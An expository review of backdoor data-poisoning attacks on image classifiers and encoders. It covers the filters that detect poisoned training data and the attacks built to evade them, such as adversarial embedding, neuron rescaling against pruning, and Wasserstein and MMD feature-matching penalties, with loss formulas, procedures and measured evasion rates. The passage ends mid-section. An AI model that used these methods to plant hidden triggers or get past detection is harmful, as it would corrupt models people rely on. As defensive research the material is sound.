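# Poisoning attacks that suppress latent separability

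## What poisoned-data filters look for in a network's features

In a backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker adds a small number of altered examples to a model's training data. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it outputs a class the attacker chose, called the target class. The hidden rule connecting the trigger to the target class is the backdoor. Ordinary testing does not expose this rule because clean test images do not contain the trigger.

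The best-known early example, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), used traffic signs. The researchers copied images of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of each sign, and relabelled the copies as speed-limit signs. They then trained a sign detector on a mixture of these and clean images. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A small fixed block of pixels like the yellow square is called a patch trigger. Other attacks blend a faint second picture over the whole image or warp it slightly.

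Most research on detecting such attacks uses small image benchmarks, such as CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000 each, and GTSRB has 39,209 training images of German traffic signs, spread unevenly over 43 classes.

### Latent representations and the filter-then-retrain procedure

Each layer of an image classifier turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the final layer converts its input into a class. The vector that enters the final layer is the image's latent representation, also called its features. It has 64 entries in ResNet-20, a small network common in this literature, and 1,280 in MobileNet-V2. Because the final layer only draws linear boundaries through this space, two images with quite different features can receive the same class, and dataset filters use this fact to look for poisoned images.

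A defender who holds a dataset of doubtful origin first trains a model on all of it, including any poisoned examples. The defender then runs every training example through this model, records the features, and searches each class for examples whose features sit apart from the rest. After deleting those examples, the defender trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data. The defender deploys only this second model and uses the first only to find suspicious examples.

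Filters look for poison in the features of a network trained on the poisoned data because the raw images are not enough. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) ran their detector directly on pixels and found the signal too weak, even without the random flips and shifts that would have moved the trigger around. Training amplifies the signal because the trigger predicts the label so well.

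Relying on features from a model trained on the suspect data is a weakness. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that changes only labels, not images. They applied the same detection test to different features. With dogs as the source class and cats as the target, the test scored 0.546 on the poisoned model's own features, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It scored 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image encoder that had never processed the labels, whereas the poisoned model had fitted them. Label-only attacks are a special case, but the filters described below all rely on features from a model trained on the suspect data.

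### The latent separability assumption

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) named and precisely stated the idea behind these filters in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The latent separability assumption applies to the features of a model trained in the standard way on a poisoned dataset. It holds that the poisoned and clean training examples labeled as the target class form separate clusters, while the examples of any other class form a single homogeneous cluster. A filter therefore needs a test to find the class with two clusters and a rule for deciding which cluster to delete.

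There are several explanations for why a network separates poisoned images from clean ones in its features. According to Tran and colleagues, the trigger alone is a strong clue to the label, so training amplifies it until it stands out in the features. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, argue that the two kinds of image get the same label from different features. For example, the network labels a clean speed-limit sign using the features of speed-limit signs, but gives a poisoned stop sign that label using the features of a stop sign plus a sticker. Qi and colleagues add that the network may learn a separate shortcut for triggered images, in which case nothing in training pushes the two groups together.

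None of this proves the assumption, and a clean class with natural sub-groups might also split. Both 2018 teams tested this possibility. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets" and planted images of cars in it, and their filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. Chen and colleagues merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and still separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that a network is unlikely to separate 7s from 8s when it never has to distinguish them, but it must still distinguish both from 4s.

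The pattern also held for later attacks. Qi and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each example's average distance to its own group with its distance to the other group and approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart. Six attacks not designed to reduce this separation scored between 0.26 and 0.47 on CIFAR-10. Two filters from 2021, SCAn and SPECTRE, rely on the same assumption as the two from 2018.

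### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' filter treats poisoned examples as outliers. If a class contains a minority whose average features differ from those of the majority, the class's features spread out more along the line between the two averages. The filter finds the direction of greatest spread and ranks examples by their distance from the class average along it.

For each class, the steps are:

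1. Compute the average feature vector and subtract it from every example's features.
2. Find the top singular vector *v* of the resulting matrix, which is the direction in which the class varies most.
3. Give each example the score ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)², where *R*(*x*) is its feature vector and *R̄* is the class average.
4. Delete the highest-scoring examples, up to 1.5 times an assumed upper bound on the number of poisoned ones.

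The defender then retrains from a random start on what is left.

A lemma by Tran and colleagues gives a condition that guarantees the ranking works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² bound the variance of both the clean and poisoned groups in every direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some cut-off along *v* puts less than a fraction ε of either group on the wrong side. The guarantee requires a wider gap when the poisoned share is smaller, about 11σ at 5% and 14σ at 2.9%, which shows why small shares are harder to filter. The filter may still work at narrower gaps, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and Tran and colleagues did not try to tighten the constant.

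When Tran and colleagues added mislabelled planes to the bird class, the average feature vector, about 79 units long, moved by only 6.2 units. But the largest singular value, which measures how far the features spread along their main direction, rose from 1,194 to 1,613.

In the main tests of the spectral signature filter, the attacker added 250 or 500 images to a CIFAR-10 class, each with a small mark as the trigger. In one run with 250 images and horse as the target, the backdoored network classified 99.8% of triggered test images as the target. The filter removed every poisoned image, and the rate fell to 1.0% after retraining, compared with 0.8% for a network trained on clean data. In a run that targeted the bird class, 57 of the 250 poisoned images survived the filter, but the retrained network's rate was still only 2.0%. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025)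 applies the method to models trained on program code.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues look for the two clusters more directly. Their method records the output of the last hidden layer for each training example, reduces it to ten numbers with independent component analysis (a technique that re-expresses data as a few statistically independent signals), and runs 2-means clustering on each class. It reduces the data before clustering because distances between points are much less informative in very high dimensions.

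2-means always returns two clusters, even when a class contains no poison, so the main difficulty is deciding which clusters are suspicious. The most reliable test in the experiments also took the most computation. The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the examples left out. The model mostly assigns clean examples their existing label and poisoned examples their original class. Tests that need less computation measure how well two clusters fit the class or how large each cluster is. In a class with 15% poison, one cluster held almost exactly 15% of the examples. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, although the most uneven split was 70/30.

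When Qi and colleagues implemented the filter, they deleted any cluster smaller than 35% of its class, so a clean class that splits 70/30 would lose 30% of its images.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 10% of the data poisoned, the method told poisoned from clean examples with almost 100% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It also scored 100% on a set of US road signs and on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature, "travelerthehorse". However, these tests used high poisoning rates. On the road signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so their results provide little evidence about attacks that succeed with far fewer poisoned images.

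### How researchers score a filter

Qi and colleagues use four measures, and most of the literature uses them or close equivalents. The first two evaluate the filter itself. The elimination rate is the share of payload samples (training examples that carry the trigger and the target class's label) that the filter removes, and the sacrifice rate is the share of clean examples that it removes by mistake. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report essentially the same quantities for *SCR*, a recent detector, as true positive and false positive rates. The other two measures evaluate the model retrained on the examples the filter keeps. They are its accuracy on clean test images and its attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class.

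Spectral signatures and activation clustering both work well against an undisguised patch attack. With 150 payload samples in CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.9% without any defence. Spectral signatures removed 98.0% of the payload samples and 4.2% of the clean data, which lowered the retrained model's ASR to 1.3%. Activation clustering removed all of the payload samples and 7.1% of the clean data, which lowered the ASR to 1.1%. Clean accuracy changed by a tenth of a percentage point in both cases.

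The attack success rate (ASR) after retraining deserves more weight than the elimination rate, because how much damage the surviving poison does depends on the attack. The 57 poisoned images left in the bird class had almost no effect, but in a network trained by Qi and colleagues, 50 images with a blended trigger gave an ASR of 69.7%. Dey and Islam also found that ranking the poison better doesn't always lower attack success. An established method for finding wrong labels ranked the poison better than their own audit did on two of their four pairs of classes, and on the dog-to-cat pair, attack success after retraining was 2.6 times as high with that method as with their audit.

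Even a perfect defence does not bring the attack success rate (ASR) to zero. Dey and Islam trained a network on entirely clean labels and found that it still classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, through ordinary confusion between the two animals. For trucks and deer, the figure was 0.1%. An ASR of 6% after retraining can therefore mean that the defence fully removed the backdoor for one pair of classes, but that it partly failed for another.

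### Two poison rates, and what a filter costs

Papers on this subject use "the poison rate" to mean either the overall poison rate, which is the poisoned fraction of the whole training set, or the class poison share, which is the poisoned fraction of the target class and the ε in the lemma above. A filter that works class by class depends on the class poison share.

Suppose an attacker picks 150 CIFAR-10 images at random from all classes, adds the trigger and relabels them as the target class. The poison is 0.3% of the 50,000 training images. About 15 of the images already belonged to the target class, so that class grows from 5,000 to roughly 5,135 images, of which about 2.9% are poisoned. The same percentage can therefore describe very different amounts of poison, depending on which measure is used. Tran and colleagues' 5% is a share of the target class, or 250 images. In *Bypassing Backdoor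 Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019), 5% is a share of the whole training set, which on CIFAR-10 means 2,500 images and about a third of the enlarged target class.

Some attacks also plant regularisation samples, or cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their true labels. These count towards the total number of altered images but not towards the payload, and Yang and colleagues report the cover rate separately.

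*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of malicious documents needed for a backdoor stayed almost the same across language models trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens of text. A count of poisoned documents can therefore be more informative than a percentage.

Spectral signatures removes images from every class, because the defender does not know which one the attacker chose. With 150 payload samples, Qi and colleagues had it delete 1.5 × 150 = 225 images from each of the ten classes, although all the poison sits in one class. That is 2,250 images, or 4.5% of the dataset. If the filter catches all 150 poisoned images, it still deletes 2,100 clean ones, which is 4.2% of the clean data. If it catches none, it deletes 4.5% of the clean data. The sacrifice rates that Qi and colleagues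 report for this filter on poisoned CIFAR-10 range from 4.2% to 4.5%, so they are almost no help in judging whether it worked.

The rule deletes more data when a dataset has more classes. At the same overall poisoning rate of 0.3%, it would delete up to 19% of GTSRB, which has 43 classes. Qi and colleagues measured sacrifice rates of about 18%.

These calculations also make the defense look better than it is, since they assume the defender knows the size of the attack. When Dey and Islam ran SPECTRE with a budget that a defender could set without knowing this, it stopped the label-only attack on trucks and deer but deleted 20% of every class. Their own audit on DINOv2 features deleted 6% and produced a more accurate model with lower attack success.

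### What the attacker controls

Published attacks differ in how much of the training the attacker controls, and results under one assumption do not carry over to the other. In a poison-only attack, the adversary alters some of the training data and nothing else. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) described this scenario as weak and realistic. It fits data scraped from the web or labelled by paid strangers. The attacker may still know a lot about the victim's system. Tran and colleagues, for example, allow the attacker to know the network architecture and training algorithm. In a training-controlled attack, the adversary also sets the loss function or trains the model. Gu and colleagues considered this case, in which a user pays a cloud service to do the training or downloads a finished model.

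Whether the attacker controls training determines who trains the model whose features a dataset filter examines. A poison-only attacker has to choose images in advance and hope that they blend in with clean ones after someone else trains the model, using settings the attacker cannot change. A training-controlled attacker can shape the features directly, and the filter then measures features from the attacker's own model.

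Both 2018 teams assumed the poison-only case and thought evasion would be hard. Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" in that case, though they called for further work. Tran and colleagues argued that anyone designing an undetectable attack would have to rule out spectral signatures or show that ordinary training never creates them. An attacker who controls the loss function can instead train the network not to produce the signature.

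## Attacks that control training, from 2019

In 2019, Tan and Shokri published an attack in which the attacker both poisons the data and trains the model for a customer. Ordinary training teaches a network only to match the labels in the dataset. Tan and Shokri add a second goal of keeping the features of triggered images close to those of clean ones. They built a general version, meant to defeat any defence that compares features, and another aimed at one particular defence.

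### Adversarial embedding

Tan and Shokri call the general version adversarial embedding. It divides the classifier into *H*, the layers up to the latent representation, and *C*, the layers that turn that representation into a class. The attacker adds a small separate network, the discriminator *D*, which takes a feature vector and estimates whether the image that produced it carried the trigger.

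The attack runs as follows:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way on the poisoned dataset for 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). This plants the backdoor.
2. Run clean and triggered images through *H* and collect their features.
3. Adjust *D* to lower its own loss, *L_D*, which is high when *D* assigns a high probability to the wrong answer.
4. Adjust the classifier to lower *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) − λ · *L_D*(*D*(*H*(*x*)), *B*(*x*)).
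5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

In the formula, *L* is the usual classification loss, *f* is the whole classifier, *y* is the label in the poisoned dataset, and *B*(*x*) is 1 for a triggered image and 0 for a clean one. Because of the minus sign, the classifier's total loss falls when the discriminator makes mistakes. The factor λ weights the discriminator term relative to the classification loss, and Tan and Shokri used values from 10 to 50.

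The discriminator keeps training alongside the classifier, so the classifier cannot succeed by exploiting a weakness in one fixed discriminator. Whenever *D* learns a new difference between the two kinds of image, step 4 trains the classifier to remove it. In Tan and Shokri's runs, both losses settled at constant values, and 30 epochs were enough to defeat the dataset filters. After training, the customer receives only the classifier.

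Making the backdoor work conflicts with making triggered images inseparable from clean ones. If triggered and clean images had exactly the same distribution of features, the network would give them the same distribution of labels, and the backdoor would not work. The attack can still hide triggered images among the clean images of the target class, and a filter that checks each class separately needs a difference between the two within that class.

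### What the filters removed

In their experiments, Tan and Shokri added a trigger, a white 4×4 square in the bottom right corner, to 5% of the training images and gave those images the target label. This produced 2,241 wrongly labelled images on CIFAR-10 (31% of the target class) and 1,844 on GTSRB (46%). They trained DenseNet and VGG networks on each dataset, with and without adversarial embedding, and then applied spectral signatures and activation clustering.

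They scored the clusters from activation clustering with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the two clusters match the clean and poisoned groups exactly and close to 0 when the split is random. They also assumed that the defender always deletes the cluster with the higher share of poison, which favours the defender.

| Network and dataset | Training | Poison left by spectral signatures | ASR after retraining | Clustering score | ASR after retraining without the worse cluster |
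|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.998 | 1.9% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | embedding | 46.9% | 97.3% | 0.0006 | 96.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.979 | 1.7% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | embedding | 63.0% | 97.3% | 0.182 | 76.4% |
| VGG, GTSRB | ordinary | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.997 | 1.1% |
| VGG, GTSRB | embedding | 54.4% | 90.3% | 0.642 | 74.3% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | ordinary | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.997 | 0.0% |
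| DenseNet, GTSRB | embedding | 68.5% | 89.9% | 0.271 | 91.4% |

The clearest result is for the VGG network on CIFAR-10, where spectral signatures failed to remove 54 of the 2,241 poisoned images when the attacker had trained the network normally, and 1,050 when the attacker had used adversarial embedding. Those 1,050 images were more than enough to plant the backdoor again, since Qi and colleagues planted one with 150 images that carried a patch trigger.

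Tan and Shokri gave the filter the true share of poison in the target class, which was 31% on CIFAR-10. The filter deleted 1.5 times that share, or about 46% of the class. Deleting that many images at random would leave about 54% of the poison. The filter left 46.9% with the VGG network and 63.0% with the DenseNet, so its ranking had become almost useless.

On GTSRB, the filter did worse than random deletion. It deleted about 69% of the target class, so random deletion would have left about 31% of the poison, but the filter left 54.4% and 68.5%. Most of the images it deleted must therefore have been clean. This suggests that the features still separated clean and poisoned images to some extent, and that the clean images had moved to the extremes, where the filter looks for poison. When nearly half of a class is poisoned, either group can look like the outliers.

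The clustering scores on GTSRB support this. The VGG network's score fell only from 0.997 to 0.642, so 2-means could still recover much of the true split. The backdoor still survived, with an ASR of 74.3% after retraining, presumably because even a fairly good split of 1,844 poisoned images leaves hundreds in the cluster that the defender keeps. Adversarial embedding therefore defeated both filters in all four settings, but it did not always make the features indistinguishable.

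### Rescaling neurons to escape pruning

The narrow version of the attack targets pruning, a defence that repairs a suspicious network by switching off some of its neurons. Tan and Shokri used the pruning step from Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that pushes every input into that class, and it treats an unusually small change as a likely trigger. It then measures each neuron's average activation on clean inputs and on inputs with the reconstructed trigger, and switches off neurons starting with those where the two averages differ most.

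The attacker can change that order by shrinking the activations. If a neuron's output shrinks by a factor *k*, the gap between its two averages also shrinks by *k*:

|*k* · *z_clean* − *k* · *z_trigger*| = *k* · |*z_clean* − *z_trigger*|

The attacker first trains an ordinary backdoored network, prunes it until accuracy falls by 8%, and treats the pruned neurons as the backdoor neurons. The attacker then trains a second version of the network with an extra penalty that pushes the backdoor neurons towards *k* times their activations in the first network and all the other neurons towards their original activations. Tan and Shokri set *k* to 10⁻⁵ for one network and 10⁻⁶ for another. The classification loss still applies, so the later layers have to respond correctly to a much weaker signal.

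On GTSRB with the ordinary DenseNet, pruning removed the backdoor completely and reduced accuracy by about 8%. After rescaling, pruning switched off the neurons used for normal classification. Accuracy collapsed and the ASR rose because the backdoor signal became stronger relative to the remaining signal.

Tan and Shokri report these results for only two of the four combinations of network and dataset, because in the other two pruning failed even against an ordinary backdoored network. On GTSRB with VGG, for example, accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor disappeared. They also warn that an attack fitted to one defence may not work against others.

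The general version also made pruning less effective, but this took 1,000 epochs with VGG on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 to defeat the filters. Pruning still removed the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy to 20% on a task where guessing scores 10%. The narrow version resisted pruning better.

### A defender who trains a new network

Tan and Shokri's filter results depend on an unusual defender, who skips the first training run of the usual filter-then-retrain procedure, filters the data using features from the attacker's network, and trains a new network only on what remains. A defender who can train that new network could also train one on the full dataset first and use its features instead.

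The attack changes only the training, so the images are the same with or without adversarial embedding. The "ordinary" rows in the table therefore show roughly what this more careful defender, who trains a fresh network, would find. In all four settings both filters worked, and the ASR after retraining never exceeded 1.9%. Tan and Shokri present these rows as a baseline and do not test such a defender, so this is an inference from their data. It is a strong inference because the attacker's changes to the loss function do not affect the dataset.

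The same reasoning applies after a failed filtering step. The retrained network with a 97.3% attack success rate was trained in the ordinary way on data that still contained about a thousand poisoned images. Its features should separate those images as usual, so running the filter again on this network would probably catch most of them.

*Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization* (Xia, Niu and colleagues, 2021) describes a first attempt to design poisoned images that stay concealed in any network trained on them. Xia and colleagues took a clean, trained network and searched for a trigger that pushed images into the target class while keeping their features close to those of clean images. They then poisoned a dataset with this trigger and trained a new network on it normally, but the new network did not keep the features close. In their words, it "can always optimize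 parameters that are easier for completing the task", and those parameters hide the poison less well.

Xia and colleagues give no figures for this attempt, but they still expect a data-only attack to be possible. Adaptive-Blend, an attack from 2022, has the same aim and alters only the data.

Attacks that control training matter more when the defender has no training data. A customer may buy a finished model because training is expensive (Xia and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for one training run of the language model GPT-3). Such a customer can inspect the model or screen inputs after deployment, but any features they analyze have to come from the attacker's network. Results against activation clustering and spectral signatures are informative in this setting if they measure how well the two methods flag triggered inputs, but they are much weaker evidence about filtering a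 training set.

### The Wasserstein backdoor

Later attacks replaced the discriminator with a formula for the distance between two sets of feature vectors. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one set must move, at minimum, to turn it into the other set. This is hard to compute for vectors with hundreds of entries but easy for single numbers, which can be sorted and compared in order. A common shortcut is to project the vectors onto many random directions, compute the distance along each one and average the results.

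Doan and colleagues replaced the random directions with the weights of the network's final layer, which contain one direction per class. Their penalty is:

*R* = √( (1/*m*) · Σⱼ *W*(*F_clean* · *wⱼ*, *F_trigger* · *wⱼ*)² )

Here *m* is the number of classes, *wⱼ* is the normalised vector of final-layer weights for class *j*, *F_clean* and *F_trigger* are the features of the clean and triggered images, and *W* is the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. For CIFAR-10, this method uses only ten directions, while the usual method typically needs 1,000 to 10,000 random ones.

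The trigger in this attack is not a fixed pattern. A second network, the generator, produces a faint layer of noise for each image, and the attacker limits the change to any pixel to 0.01. The classifier and the generator train with different objectives:

- The classifier minimises an equal mix of its loss on clean images with their true labels and its loss on triggered images with the target label.
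- The generator minimises the classifier's loss on triggered images with the target label, plus the penalty *R*.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker alternates between training the generator and the classifier for 50 epochs, then freezes the generator and trains only the classifier for another 450. The full attack reached an attack success rate of 99% and a clean accuracy of 94%.

Because the penalty appears only in the generator's objective, the last 450 epochs are close to ordinary training on clean and triggered images. The features of the two sets still overlapped afterwards, so the learned noise may account for some of the concealment. However, the classifier started those epochs from weights trained alongside the generator. A defender's new network would start from random weights, and in Xia and colleagues' attempt that was enough to undo the concealment. Doan and colleagues do not test this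 case. They assume the attacker has access to the victim model's structure and parameters.

They test activation clustering and report an adjusted Rand index of 0.0002 for VGG on CIFAR-10, 0.038 for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.014 for DenseNet on GTSRB. For VGG on GTSRB the index was 0.101, compared with 0.642 for adversarial embedding. Their scores for adversarial embedding match Tan and Shokri's published values exactly, so the comparison is probably between two sets of experiments rather than within a single controlled one.

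There is less evidence on retraining. Next to the clustering scores, Doan and colleagues list "attack" figures of 99.7% to 99.9% for their own method. The figures they list for adversarial embedding are Tan and Shokri's success rates after filtering and retraining, but Doan and colleagues do not say whether they measured their own the same way. For spectral signatures, they plot the outlier scores of 5,000 clean and 500 triggered samples and find no clear separation, but they do not report removing any images and retraining.

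In their supplementary material, Doan and colleagues reported a normalised Wasserstein distance between clean and triggered CIFAR-10 images that the network assigned to the same class. The distance was 0.084 for their attack and 0.261 for LIRA, an earlier attack that also learns its trigger but has no penalty on features. Two random halves of the clean data were 0.027 apart. The penalty therefore removed about two thirds of the distance, but the triggered images were still about three times as far from the clean ones as the two clean halves were from each other.

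The penalty also has a gap because, on CIFAR-10, it compares the network's 512-entry features along only ten directions. Two groups could match along all ten and still differ along others. Doan and colleagues offer a proof that their measure is a true distance, but it assumes that the projections lose no information, which cannot hold for every set of 512-entry vectors reduced to ten numbers. Their clustering results suggest that the gap did little to weaken the attack in practice, at least against that filter.

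*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) raises a different objection. It proposes backdoor distance as a way to judge how detectable an attack is. According to the paper, moving triggered features closer to clean ones lowers one part of this distance but raises another, because the triggered inputs become less likely under the distribution of ordinary inputs. The overall distance may therefore not shrink.

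### Matching features at several layers

Tan and Shokri applied their discriminator to a single latent representation, and Doan and colleagues measured their distance at the layer before the final classifier. Xia and colleagues asked whether a defender could look at earlier layers instead. They trained backdoored networks normally, using four triggers (a patch, a blended picture, a wave pattern and a slight warp), four network designs and two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and the face dataset CelebA), and measured features at three depths in each network.

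For each case, they used three distance measures to compare the distance between triggered images and clean images of the target class with the distance between the target class and its nearest neighbouring class. In 69.8% of the combinations, the first distance was larger on all three measures. The separation was large at all three depths, so a filter could use any of them.

Their attack adds a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of vectors using a similarity function *k*, called a kernel:

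MMD²(*X*, *Y*) = average of *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average of *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average of *k*(*x*, *y*)

The first two terms measure how similar the members of each set are to one another, and the last measures how similar the two sets are to each other. If the sets come from the same distribution, the terms roughly cancel. The attacker trains the network to minimise:

loss on clean images + loss on poisoned images + λ × average over the chosen layers of MMD²(clean target-class features, triggered features)

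This method compares triggered images only with clean images of the target class. It therefore avoids the conflict in adversarial embedding, where the discriminator compares triggered images with clean images of every class.

With λ set to 0.3 and the penalty applied at three layers, average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.7% to 90.2%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 99.2%. At all three layers, triggered images were now typically closer to the clean target class than any other class was.

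Xia and colleagues also tried the penalty on the last hidden layer alone. The features at that layer then matched, but the difference at the earliest of the three layers grew slightly. A defender using that earlier layer could still detect triggered images almost perfectly on CIFAR-10, with an average F1 score of 0.962 for activation clustering and 0.985 for spectral signatures. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are triggered with the share of triggered images that are flagged, and 1 is perfect. This is a serious weakness in attacks that match features at only one layer.

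With the penalty on all three layers, both methods failed at every layer. For activation clustering on CIFAR-10, the average F1 score at the three layers fell from 0.986, 0.997 and 0.979 to 0.598, 0.546 and 0.645. The test sets contained equal numbers of clean and triggered images, so a method that flagged every image would score 0.667. The scores that Xia and colleagues report as a drop to 60–70% are therefore no better than guessing.

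Xia and colleagues ran the detectors on test images, using the attacker's network, and gave the defender about 200 images known to be clean. Their results therefore apply to a customer who screens incoming inputs. They did not test filtering a training set and retraining. Half of the test inputs carried the trigger, which makes detection easier than when 3% do, so the detectors' failure is strong evidence that the attack is effective.

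Gaussian kernels hid the triggered images better than a linear kernel, although the linear kernel also weakened detection substantially. A linear kernel reduces MMD to the distance between the two averages, so it ignores differences in spread or shape, while Gaussian kernels respond to those too.

Matching features did not hide the backdoor from Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest change that moves every image into the target class. When Xia and colleagues ran this search on networks trained with the penalty, it still found the patch trigger, though it worked less well on CelebA than on CIFAR-10. The search uses the network's outputs, so it can easily find a small patch that reliably changes them, however well the features match.

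Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, also force the features of triggered images to mix with those of clean ones. Their trigger changes fewer than 1% of an image's pixels, each by a single brightness level.

### WaNet's noise mode

The WaNet attack (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) changes the training examples but not the loss function. Its trigger is a slight, smooth warp of the whole image. The attacker picks one warp at random and uses it for every triggered image. When 40 people judged whether traffic-sign images were genuine, they were wrong 28% of the time with WaNet's images and at most 7.7% of the time with those of four earlier attacks.

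Ordinary training with this trigger gave a working backdoor, but Neural Cleanse detected it. The network had learned tiny pixel-level traces that the distortion leaves behind, and a few scattered points were enough to set it off. To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran prepare each training image in one of three ways:

- With 70% probability, the image and its label stay as they are.
- With 10% probability, the image gets the chosen distortion and the target label.
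- With 20% probability, the image gets the chosen distortion plus random noise in the distortion itself, and it keeps its true label.

Nguyen and Tran call the third option the noise mode. It leaves pixel-level traces of distortion in images with many different labels, so the traces no longer predict the target class and the network has to learn the exact distortion. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had an attack success rate of 99.55%. It classified images with a random distortion correctly 93.55% of the time, close to its 94.15% accuracy on clean images. The trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed from this network looked like the one it finds in a clean network.

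Two out of three distorted images in this scheme keep their true labels. This makes the noise mode an early relative of regularisation samples, but its images carry an altered version of the trigger instead of the trigger itself. Nguyen and Tran added the noise mode to make the network respond to one exact trigger, not to bring triggered and clean features together. They assume an attacker with complete control of training, but the noise mode only requires control over the images and labels. An attacker limited to data poisoning could in principle supply the same mixture, though it would mean altering 30% of the dataset.

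Nguyen and Tran do not consider dataset filters, since their customer receives a finished model instead of training one. They still checked their WaNet attack for a spectral signature, using 5,000 clean and 1,172 triggered CIFAR-10 samples. The outlier scores of the two groups overlapped completely. Nguyen and Tran suggest that earlier backdoors relied on a few dominant neurons and that WaNet's does not.

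Doan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their supplement, WaNet's triggered images form groups completely separate from the clean images of the same class. On CIFAR-10 the distance between the two was 0.253, about nine times the distance between two halves of the clean data, and they report that WaNet also fails against activation clustering. Both findings could be true, because spectral signatures examines a single direction, and two groups can overlap along that direction while differing along others. Doan and colleagues' measure covers more directions, so it is better evidence of whether the features match. However, WaNet was the rival method in their comparison, and neither team tested the question by filtering a dataset and retraining a network.

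### Text-to-image models and self-supervised encoders

Attackers can add the same kind of penalty when training other types of model. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2025) describes a backdoor in a model that generates images from text prompts. The trigger is a particular sentence structure, and the loss includes a kernel-based distance similar to MMD. The paper reports that the attack had an ASR of 97.5% and evaded three detection methods in more than 98% of cases.

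*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) attacks image encoders that a provider trains by self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels. An encoder turns images into feature vectors. Other people build small classifiers on top of it for their own tasks, and a backdoor in the encoder carries over to those classifiers.

The attacker in DSBA is the encoder's provider, who fully controls its design and training. Wang and colleagues state that the attack applies only when customers take an encoder from an untrusted source. Like adversarial embedding, DSBA therefore requires control of training, and it does not show that poisoned data alone can go undetected in a network the defender trains. Customers receive only the encoder, so they have no poisoned training set to filter.

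DSBA alternates between training a generator that makes a different faint trigger for each image and training the encoder. One term of the encoder's loss pulls triggered images towards the features of the target class, and another keeps them visually similar to the originals. A third term matches the distributions of clean and triggered features:

*L_dist* = λ₁ · JS(*P_clean*, *P_trigger*) + λ₂ · ( ‖μ_clean − μ_trigger‖² + ‖σ_clean − σ_trigger‖² )

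JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. The other part compares the averages (μ) and spreads (σ) of the two sets of features.

Wang and colleagues trained encoders on three image datasets and tested each on three classification tasks. The ASR ranged from 93.1% to 99.7%. When they trained the encoder on STL-10 and built a CIFAR-10 classifier on it, the ASR was 99.67% and clean accuracy was 84.15%, compared with 83.22% for an encoder without a backdoor. WaNet, which they adapted to the same setting, never exceeded an ASR of 16.5%.

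They also tested Beatrix, a 2023 detector that looks for anomalies in features. It was more than 96.9% accurate against BadEncoder, an earlier encoder attack with a visible patch, but less than 50% accurate, no better than guessing, against DSBA. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, BadEncoder's triggered images form a separate cluster, while DSBA's are mixed in with the clean images.

It is unclear how much the distribution-matching term helps the attack evade Beatrix. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the ASR was 99.51% and the accuracy 84.16%, both practically unchanged. They say the term makes statistical detection harder, but their table for this comparison has no detection scores. Beatrix may have failed because of the matched distributions, the individual triggers, or the pull towards the target class's features.

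## Source-specific triggers and the detector built to catch them, 2019 to 2021

Most of the attacks described so far depend on control of the training process. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied what an attacker could achieve by altering only the training data. Their attacker knows the victim's network design, optimiser and training settings but cannot interfere with training or see the trained weights. Before designing the attack, the researchers measured how much an ordinary trigger alone determines the network's classification.

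### How far an ordinary trigger dominates

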